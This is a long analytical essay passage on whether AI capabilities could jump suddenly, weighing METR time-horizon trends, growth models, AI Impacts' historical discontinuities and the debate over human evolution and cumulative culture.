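Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests a different kind of threshold. A one-hour task such as finding a bug is hard to divide among several people because each action depends on the last, but software projects that take months are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. Once agents can consistently do tasks of about 80 hours, some could act as managers and assign pieces to others, and together they might make progress on projects of any size. A modest increase in the length of task agents can handle would then lead to a huge increase in what they can build.

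Cotra thinks dividing a long project into smaller tasks probably won't fully work, because people on such a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that nobody has written down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

Splitting a project into parts doesn't help much unless something checks each part. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each right half the time, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.1%. With a perfect check after each part and unlimited retries, it finishes after about 20 attempts in total. If the check misses one in ten bad parts, the chance that the whole project is sound drops to 39%. So the threshold depends on how well agents can judge work as well as on how long they can work.

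### Feedback between agency and learning

So far, the two abilities have grown independently. Suppose instead that they help each other, with each growing in proportion to the other:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kL, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = kA$$

If they start out equal, both grow exponentially at the rate *k*. The result is different if each grows in proportion to their product:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{dL}{dt} = kAL \quad\Rightarrow\quad A(t) = L(t) = \frac{1}{1-kt}$$

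The solution on the right assumes that both start at 1. It reaches infinity when *t* is 1/*k*, which is year 10 if *k* is 0.1 a year.

| Growth rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the other ability | 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.23 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| In proportion to the product | 1 | 1.11 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

Nothing real can grow to infinity, so some limit the equations leave out, such as computing power or the time experiments take, would have to slow the growth before year 10. Growth like this could still feel like a jump, even though it is continuous. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third 15 months.

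After one year the two rules differ by about half a percent, far less than the error in any measurement of AI capability, so no one can tell from the early years alone which rule applies.

Growth runs away only if doubling both abilities more than doubles the speed at which they improve. Under the product rule, it quadruples the speed. If progress also becomes twice as hard with every doubling, the speed only doubles, and growth is exponential again. If difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows in percentage terms despite the feedback. A forecast of runaway growth therefore needs evidence that agency and learning help each other enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

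### A multiplicative model that predicted a plateau

All the models above leave out ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put them in and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from people who expect a jump. Their model, published in February 2026, multiplies the quality of the underlying language model by a term for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

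Here *h* is the time horizon and *d* is the model's release date. The function *b* describes the base model, and *r* describes reasoning and is zero for models without it. The two constants set how much each contributes. The formula has the same form as multiplying agency by 1 + *L*, but in the main version *b* and *r* both follow S-curves, which rise exponentially, slow after an inflection point and then level off.

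Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, staggered in time, grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve flattens, and stops growing after the last one flattens. If AI progress works this way, the long exponential trend will last only as long as people keep finding new technologies to take over from those that have stopped improving.

The model was fitted to 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit placed the base model's inflection point in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. A single S-curve fitted directly to the time horizons had an inflection point that was already in the past, in June 2025.

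The fit is less impressive than the error scores suggest. The mean squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the product of S-curves and 340 for METR's exponential, but these are errors in raw time, and METR fitted its curve to logarithms. In raw time, missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% counts almost 20 times as much as missing a 4-minute horizon by 100%, so the score depends mostly on the newest few models. A version with two exponentials can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly by shrinking its reasoning term to nothing, yet it had an error of 2,875 because the researchers fitted it to individual task results and then scored it on something else. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their model has more parameters. They offer the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

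Results from 2026 are strong evidence against the plateau. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the single S-curve places in June 2025. METR's original estimates for o3 and Grok 4, which came out shortly before and after that date, were 94 and 109 minutes, implying a ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra warns against taking that number literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower bound is above the ceiling. The model also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

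The product of S-curves allowed for growth until the middle of the year, so it should be tested against later data. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to only about six hours by July. Progress was therefore faster than the exponential that Ge and colleagues had thought too optimistic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found, by a different measure, that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before.

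The evidence is less clear for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmarks, with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, which imply about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Performance on messy work is still growing, but slowly, which is what one would expect if judgement were now the models' weakest ability.

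Ge and colleagues could reply that 2026 must have brought a new breakthrough, since they predict a plateau only if there is none. That may be true, but unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a breakthrough, their model is compatible with both a plateau and continued growth. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, makes a milder prediction that is easier to check. It forecasts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once, and after that, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total budget. This reasoning seems sound, but METR's November figures show no such slowdown so far.

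## How often have other technologies jumped?

Equations can show how a jump might happen, but not how often technologies jump. The biggest attempt to measure this frequency is AI Impacts' collection of historical cases, which several researchers compiled between 2015 and 2019.

### How AI Impacts found its cases

To find jumps, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people, and searching Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). It also offered $50 to $500 for each example until November 2016 (AI Impacts, 2015). It never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions, many of them for lack of data.

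For each case they pursued, the researchers chose a measure that the invention should have improved and collected past records for it. They compared each new record with the earlier trend, which they usually treated as linear or exponential, and looked for moderate jumps (over 10 years' worth of progress at once) and large ones (over 100 years' worth). They called a jump robust if one of them judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out. Progress that only caught up with the earlier trend didn't count, so if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the method gives a discontinuity of zero.

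Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends, though the project's main page counts 38. Ten events caused large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
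- nuclear weapons
- intercontinental missiles
- a high-temperature superconductor

Another five events caused moderate, robust jumps. A further 48 advanced some trend by at least ten years' worth of progress, and often more than a hundred, but the earlier trends were too unclear for these jumps to be remarkable.

About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had one such jump per thousand years. These jumps were more common than Grace had expected, and they accounted for about 14% of all progress.

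### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

Engineers can rate an explosive by the kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. The "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500, another eleven doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gets about 7,000 years. Other assumptions about the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

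However, nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The same explosive power from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or $111,000 with the whole programme's cost spread across the first nine. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search harder for small improvements in those measures.

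Explosive power by weight jumped so far partly because, a few years before 1945, most physicists didn't think a nuclear bomb was possible, so nobody was paying for weak versions. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that nuclear weapons were already worth building when people discovered them. A commenter under *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* adds that the bomb's designers had the theory first, so they could calculate the greatest possible yield and aim for it. Thomas Savery, by contrast, built a commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such engines could be. AI looks more like steam in this respect, since researchers mostly learn how well a method works by trying it. AI developers also already know that continual learning would be valuable, though a method for it could still come as a surprise.

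Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but only when they are cold enough. Physicists found the first one in 1911, at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose to just under 30 K, which theory seemed to set as the limit. Then in 1986 two researchers tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen instead of metal alloys, and one of the ceramics superconducted at 35 K. A year later, a related ceramic did so at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) puts the earlier pace at 0.41 K a year, so the extra 58 K equaled 140 years of progress at that pace. The record then rose by 5.7 K a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

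A weaker version did come first here, a 35 K ceramic that gave a year's warning of the main jump. It was 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend, which Grace doesn't count as robust.

The change of pace is also typical. Grace found sharp changes of pace in 15 trends, and in 14 of those trends at least one such change coincided with a jump. This was a quick count, but if it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

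### Penicillin

Grace and her colleagues checked whether penicillin caused a jump in progress against syphilis, one of its main uses. They found no jump of ten years in American cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An older drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well for patients who took it, but taking it was horrible, and penicillin's main advantage was that patients could bear it. Even that may not have been a jump, because treatment was already improving quickly. Not long before, doctors were still prescribing mercury, and some had begun to treat syphilis by infecting patients with malaria. Penicillin may still have caused a jump against some other disease.

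The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, is a less certain example. It used about 60% less energy than a method from eight years earlier, but the previous improvement had saved at least 50% in only two years. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) suggests that the Haber process was simply the improvement that made ammonia affordable, although AI Impacts has withdrawn its verdict while it checks a problem with the data. Farming didn't change immediately, and production of a rival fertiliser peaked in 1945, about thirty years after the Haber process reached industrial scale.

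### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in features that are good to have but aren't the main point of a product, such as a ship's size. They were much rarer in measures of how well the product does its job. The table gives AI Impacts' figures, which include jumps that weren't robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
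| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

One determined person can sometimes cause a jump in a single feature of a technology. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds, and lost money for years. For AI, this suggests that a jump on a single benchmark would be less surprising, and less important, than a jump in how much useful work AI can do.

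A technology can also jump ahead of trend when its first version works poorly. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending short messages 2,085 years ahead of trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. So people who expect poor early versions and people who expect a jump can both be right about the same invention.

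### A survey of fifty technologies

AI Impacts' researchers chose trends that they thought had jumped, so their 32% is not a base rate. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps in the first two groups as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. If only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 8%.

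To get a yearly rate, Sempere left out printing and measured how long the other technologies took to show a big jump. He counted from 1750 or from when work on the technology began, whichever was later. The average wait was 88 years, or about a 1% chance of a jump each year for a technology that jumps at some point. The rate depends heavily on the starting date. When he included printing and counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years and the chance fell to 0.1% a year.

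Both collections have some biases that raise their share of jumps and others that lower it. AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps and offered a reward for finding them, which pushes its share up, so it treats 32% as a loose upper bound. But its researchers followed some trends for only a short period, and they could have missed real jumps where the data were poor. For example, one set of figures shows the price of aluminium falling from $8 to $0.58 a pound at some point between 1887 and 1895, after falling by only $1 in the previous fifteen years. Prices from other sources differ by orders of magnitude, so AI Impacts left aluminium out of its count. Sempere, who didn't need a data series, rated it as a big jump.

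Sempere warns that his own interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. His list includes the transistor because of a type invented in 1959 that later made integrated circuits possible. Commenters under *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* pointed out that this type was at first slower and less reliable than the one it replaced, and that computing per dollar kept improving at almost the same pace. His categories are also so broad that one like "the history of robotics" has many chances to contain a jump, so the rate for any single measure should be lower. But a quick read can miss jumps. Sempere picked one invention in cryptography and rated it as medium, while one commenter thought the real jump was a different invention, a 1976 method that lets strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

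AI Impacts had investigated areas that overlapped with eight of Sempere's technologies, and had found large, robust jumps in three of them. This roughly supports his assumption that a third would pass, but eight is a very small sample.

### Did any jump come from joining two abilities?

None of AI Impacts' ten large, robust jumps clearly came from combining two complementary abilities. The first non-stop transatlantic flight comes closest, because a plane needed both speed and range to break the record for crossing the ocean. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could cross without stopping until 1919, when planes were about four times as fast as liners. Sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed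 therefore showed up in the record all at once, and AI Impacts puts the resulting jump at 351 years.

This looks a lot like an overhang, because planes were already fast but could not yet fly far enough. Range was also improving gradually, but the record jumped because it required a complete crossing, and a plane that could fly 90% of the way across the Atlantic didn't count. Gradual gains in agency and learning could cause a similar jump on tasks where partial success is worth nothing, though early gains would be visible on tasks where it has some value.

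Someone who followed planes as well as ocean crossings could have seen the jump coming. Grace says the same of intercontinental missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any plane. This is a reason to measure AI's learning ability separately, even while that ability adds little to what agents can do.

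Two other technologies combined parts that already existed. One was Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, according to Sempere, who rates it as only a possible, medium jump. The other was printing in Europe, which benefited from metal type and from the cheap paper that water-powered mills had been making since the 13th century. Printing produced the slope change in book production, but the evidence for a jump is unclear. These cases suggest that combining known parts can matter enormously without causing a large jump, but two cases can't establish a rule. Grace wondered whether trends that depend on more parts are generally smoother. The eight trends closest to basic physics are evidence against this, because they should have few parts but weren't especially jumpy.

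### Applying these rates to AI

Sempere's figures imply that a technology we know nothing else about has about a 0.1% to 0.2% chance of a large, robust jump each year. For AI, he raised this to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, but admitted he had no principled method for the adjustment.

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies. None convinced its researchers that the chance of a jump in AI was far above the base rate, though they consider the question open. The argument closest to Herd's is about uneven skills. A machine needs every skill a job requires before it can replace a person, and by the time it gains the last one, it may be far better than people at the others. For example, once self-driving cars are safe enough for the road, they might be much better than any human driver at noticing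 bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer.

AI Impacts replies that new kinds of system often replace old ones, but large jumps are rare. Until a system has all the skills a task needs, people can also supply the missing one, as drivers do when they let a computer navigate. People can partly make up for an agent's forgetting by keeping notes for it, but this works less well for the pooled learning that Patel describes, because nobody could keep notes for 10,000 copies at once.

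Another argument for a jump is that one simple idea might be enough for intelligence, which would fit Byrnes's view. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple ideas, and few of them caused jumps. It also doubts that crossing a threshold would make value for money jump. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach it, so value for money wouldn't jump even if bullet speed did. The cost of early nuclear weapons fits this argument, although AI Impacts isn't sure how well other evidence supports it.

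A commenter under *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* accepted Sempere's estimate of a 24% chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history, but put the chance of a huge jump just as AI reaches human level well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility of being wrong. The commenter reasoned that this is one particular moment in a long history, that people had already worked on AI for sixty years, and that nothing coming seemed likely to cause a jump. Herd and Byrnes would disagree with the last point, since each names a cause.

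A bigger difficulty is that AI already improves fast. The AI time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. The last column of this table shows how long the time horizon would take, at that rate, to grow by the same factor as each jump.

| Jump | Gain over the previous record | Years ahead of trend | Time at AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* (weight) | 5-fold | about 400 | 16 months |
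| Transatlantic flight (speed) | 4-fold | 351 | 14 months |
| Nuclear weapons (power by weight) | 2,250-fold | about 7,000 | 6½ years |
| Intercontinental missile (speed) | 35-fold | about 500 | 3 years |
| Superconductor (temperature) | 2.7-fold | 140 | 10 months |

Doubling a temperature isn't really comparable to doubling the length of a task, so the last column is only a rough guide. But three of these five famous jumps are about the size of gains that AI agents have been making every year or so while staying on trend. The historical rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often AI should jump ahead by a year or two of progress, which is the size of jump that matters for warning.

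### Which past technologies resemble AI?

One critic of this kind of research argued that almost anything looks continuous to someone with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, for example, but the pandemic still felt abrupt. The critic thought it more useful to ask whether change happened faster than people could respond, and suggested that progress in large ships may not have seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't used this reasoning to dismiss jumps. He counted radar as a big jump even though it improved step by step during the Second World War, because it improved so fast and made German submarines much less effective.

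The critic is right that a smooth curve doesn't guarantee enough time to respond, but it does help people who can see it. Governments can follow AI benchmarks, while the Aztecs had no way of knowing about progress in European shipbuilding.

Another critic objected that anyone can support any conclusion by choosing the right technology, period and measure. In the early 20th century, forecasters could have estimated how powerful a nuclear weapon could be from measurements of atomic masses, but not from centuries of data on explosives. By this argument, forecasters should study how AI works instead of the history of other technologies, such as bridges.

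A defender of the historical approach replied with the example of the laser. Its physical advantage over other light sources was at least as big as that of nuclear weapons over ordinary explosives, but the first laser wasn't much use. Lasers were cheap to build, so inventors could start with a bad one and improve it. Material for the first nuclear bombs was so scarce and expensive that the engineers had to solve most of the practical problems before they tested one.

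This comparison suggests that forecasts for a new AI method should consider whether a cheap, weak version would be useful. Better memory for an existing model probably would be, so companies could sell it early and improve it, as they did with lasers. Byrnes also expects cheap versions of his brain-like AI, but he thinks they will do nothing important until the method is nearly complete. If he is right, the history of the laser is a poor guide to how brain-like AI will develop.

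## Was the rise of modern humans a jump of this kind?

People who expect a jump in AI often cite human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 6 million years ago, and human brains are now roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. The gap in ability is far bigger, since people build nuclear power stations and chimpanzees make only simple tools. If a modest biological change had such an effect, a modest change to an AI might too. Herd uses the same comparison when he suggests that active understanding helped humans become much more capable than their immediate ancestors.

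### Did evolution overlook something easy?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution shaped chimpanzees to survive as chimpanzees, which hardly depended on technology, science or stored knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at those things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even though shared knowledge helps the whole group.

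On this view, progress can be smooth in whatever a process selects for and very abrupt in everything else. AI developers select for usefulness, so they should make each easy improvement as it becomes available, and usefulness should rise steadily. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in technology, where jumps were much rarer in how well a product does its job than in its incidental features.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could suddenly become superintelligent, answered the essay almost line by line in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He agreed that progress might look somewhat different when developers aim at general ability. But he argued that evolution can't have added very many genes between apes and humans, and that humans still became competent in dozens of fields their ancestors had never encountered. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals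 could also do nuclear physics. He concluded that some small changes to a mind make it enormously more general, whatever process finds them.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a design with 95% of the parts should have at least 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, can't drive cars even at ten times the human accident rate. His sketch of the human case again fits the missing-part model: chimpanzees already had perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and humans added some reflection. He accepts that weaker versions come first, as *Homo erectus* came before modern humans, but sees no reason why they must come years earlier or be worth much.

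Yudkowsky's argument shows that a small change can produce a large gain, but not that AI developers will get that gain in one step. Christiano's explains why evolution might miss an easy improvement, but developers might miss one too.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, put rough numbers on both halves of Christiano's case in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. Researchers have overlooked big ideas before, as when the field dismissed neural networks after an influential book criticised an early version. Developers might also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills they want will follow, which would repeat evolution's mistake. Ngo seems a little harsh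 on Christiano with the 30%, though, because Christiano's case only requires developers to find the big changes fairly soon, not to find every one.

### Culture as a one-time gain

Pope (2023) offers a more specific explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's capabilities suddenly leap.) An animal learns throughout its life, but its offspring inherit its genes and almost none of what it learned. Humans got around this by teaching the next generation.

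Pope estimates how much this was worth. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Suppose that only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture. Culture then still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do:

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^9}{10^4} \approx 10^5$$

These figures are guesses, based on the assumption that a brain's update is worth at least as much as evolution's. But even if they are off by a factor of a thousand, the gain is still huge. In this account, the human jump came from an overhang, because brains were already powerful learners but almost everything they learned was lost.

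AI training has no comparable waste, according to Pope, because developers put most of their computing power into one big training run instead of billions of short-lived learners. They do usually start each new model from scratch. However, if each model uses four times as much computation as the last, all the earlier ones together used only a third as much as the newest:

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{64} + \cdots = \frac{1}{3}$$

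Reusing all of it perfectly would be nice, but it wouldn't transform anything.

Pope also says that forecasters should not use evolution as evidence about AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, since we understand the causes of many past events. The objection seems sound, but if Pope is right about the cause, the size of the human gain is a poor guide to the size of any gain in AI.

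Pope's argument has a gap that matters more here. A model retains what it learns in training, but an agent running on a frozen model mostly doesn't retain what it learns while working. In this respect today's agents are quite like the animals in Pope's argument, and continual learning would do for them what culture did for humans.

AI agents must be losing much less of what they learn than animals did, though. If a training run costs $100 million, using a billion times as much computing to run the model as to train it would cost roughly a thousand times the world's annual output.

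Pope names two ways AI capability could rise fast. AI could contribute to AI research, or an AI could deliberately seek out training data to give itself new abilities, for example by running a rapid series of biology experiments. The second way combines agency with learning, much as Herd describes. Pope expects a smaller relative jump than the one culture gave humans.

### How culture starts to accumulate

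Pope draws too sharp a contrast between humans and other animals, since many animals also learn traditions from one another. Human culture differs mainly in that it is cumulative. Each generation improves on what it inherits, until people depend on techniques that none of them could have invented alone. *The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that chimpanzees have traditions and sometimes teach, but that nobody has found evidence that they build up tools with more than three parts.

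Small improvements in copying can let a skill reach many more people. If a skill passes from one person to the next, and each learner has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, it reaches 10 people on average, counting the first, before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it reaches 20, and at 99% it reaches 100. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives this as a reason why culture might suddenly become much more useful to a species as its other abilities improve.

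The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is closely associated with the idea that people owe their success to this accumulated knowledge more than to individual cleverness. In a model he published in 2004, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then somebody gets lucky and improves on it. The group's average skill changes in each generation by

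$$\Delta z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people in the group. A bigger group has more chances of a lucky improvement. In a group of 300 with β equal to 1, average skill falls by about 0.7 each generation if α is 7, until the technique is too crude to be worth much. If α is 6, skill rises by about 0.3 each generation for as long as those conditions last.

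So a slightly better way of learning can turn a steady loss of skills into a steady gain. The group's level of skill doesn't jump when this happens. Its rate of change rises to just above zero, and the difference would take many generations to notice. Henrich's model also implies that a group can lose skills when it shrinks or becomes isolated, even if nobody's brain changes.

### Comparing children with apes

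If the main change was in learning from others, the difference should show up early in life. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward after somebody moved it, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved communicating, reading another person's intentions, and copying a demonstrated solution.

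| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues argue that children start out better than other apes at learning from others, but not more generally intelligent, and that their other cognitive advantages come later, through this learning. That would fit Pope and Henrich's account very well.

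The results for individual tasks are not quite as neat as the averages, because children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes and lost only on the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. This would be closer to Herd's active understanding than to a talent for copying.

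Leavens, Bard and Hopkins object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017) that studies like this test apes and children under very different conditions. In this study, the experimenters were human, each child had a parent in the room, and some of the apes sat behind a mesh. Herrmann and her colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects, and shyness didn't predict anyone's social score. But these results don't rule out effects of upbringing, such as a child's two years of practice at copying adults.

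The physical tasks may also be too blunt. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tasks. If the tasks can't separate a baboon from a chimpanzee, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that their minds work equally well. The chimpanzees compared with the toddlers were also ten years old on average. These objections probably don't explain away the large gap in copying, but they may undermine the claim that nothing else differs.

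### A revolution or a slow assembly?

Fossils show that brain size in the human line doubled about twice in seven million years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that the earliest members had brains of around 350 millilitres and that the average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 millilitres. Brains have shrunk slightly since the peak, so farming, writing and industry all arrived without further brain growth.

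Human brain size grew in two long phases, each following a long phase with little change, according to *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022). Toolmaking followed a roughly similar course. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) dates the start of cumulative culture to the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. The step counts below come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

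| Years ago | Steps in making a stone tool | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 | Fairly steady until 2 million years ago, then growing |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Growing until 1.5 million years ago, then steady until 700,000 |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Growing until about 10,000 years ago |

The brain and the toolkit both began changing faster at around the same time, as one would expect if better learning made culture more valuable and culture then favoured better learners. The dates are too coarse to show which came first. The increase described as rapid in the last row took about 30,000 generations.

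Some archaeologists have argued for a much sharper break, in which art, trade and advanced tools appeared almost together 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, perhaps because a mutation reorganised the brain. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that this view came from a focus on Europe. They found many of the supposedly new behaviours in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, including bone tools, long-distance trade and the use of pigment. These behaviours appeared at widely separated places and times, so people seem to have developed them gradually.

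More recent work has moved away from both accounts. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, find that innovations came and went in different regions of Africa, with long periods of little change. They find neither a threshold at which the whole package appeared nor a steady accumulation across the continent. They attribute much of this pattern to how large and well connected populations were, as Henrich's model would suggest. *Continuity of the Middle Stone Age into the Holocene* reports that people in some parts of Africa were still using the older toolkits within the last 12,000 years, while groups nearby used very different ones.

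There is still a case that the rise was fairly sudden, though even then it took about 60,000 years. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* argues that innovations began to build on one another about 100,000 years ago, after far longer periods in which new techniques did not lead to others. By about 40,000 years ago, modern humans had spread across the Old World and driven the other human species there to extinction.

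### What was abrupt, and for whom

Human biology changed slowly and behaviour changed unevenly, but the human effect on the world grew abruptly. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, in the last 0.2% of the time since humans and chimpanzees split, and most of humanity's power over nature is far more recent than that. This growth was much too fast for species that can adapt only through their genes, although most of it was too slow for the people living through it to notice.

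Yudkowsky reasons from the human timescale that, since 10,000 years is very short for evolution, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month before one that is great at it. But humans advanced so quickly compared with evolution because brains learn enormously faster than genes change. There is no sign that AI training contains a second learning process with a similar advantage, so the one-month estimate doesn't follow from the human case and would need evidence about AI itself.

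The human case does weaken one reason for expecting good warning, which is that poor versions of an ability come first. Early humans with a poorer version of our intelligence existed for more than a million years, but their tools hardly improved for most of that time. An observer would have known long in advance that clever apes existed, but would have had almost no warning of what they would lead to. A better sign would have been whether skills were building up from one generation to the next or fading away. Researchers can look for the same thing in AI by checking whether lessons from one job improve an agent's work on the next, and whether that improvement continues after many jobs.

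## Did earlier changes of method in AI cause jumps?

Researchers changed how they built AI several times before 2024, and they often had test scores from before and after. Those scores can show whether a new method raised performance at once, made it rise faster afterwards, or did neither.

### Recognising images

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs had to identify what was in a photograph. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, while every other team's error rate was still above 25%. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units.

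AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate when counting errors directly, four on a logarithmic scale, and six when measuring images per mistake. All three figures are uncertain because the earlier trend is a line through only two points. They fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though even three years of progress is a lot in this field.

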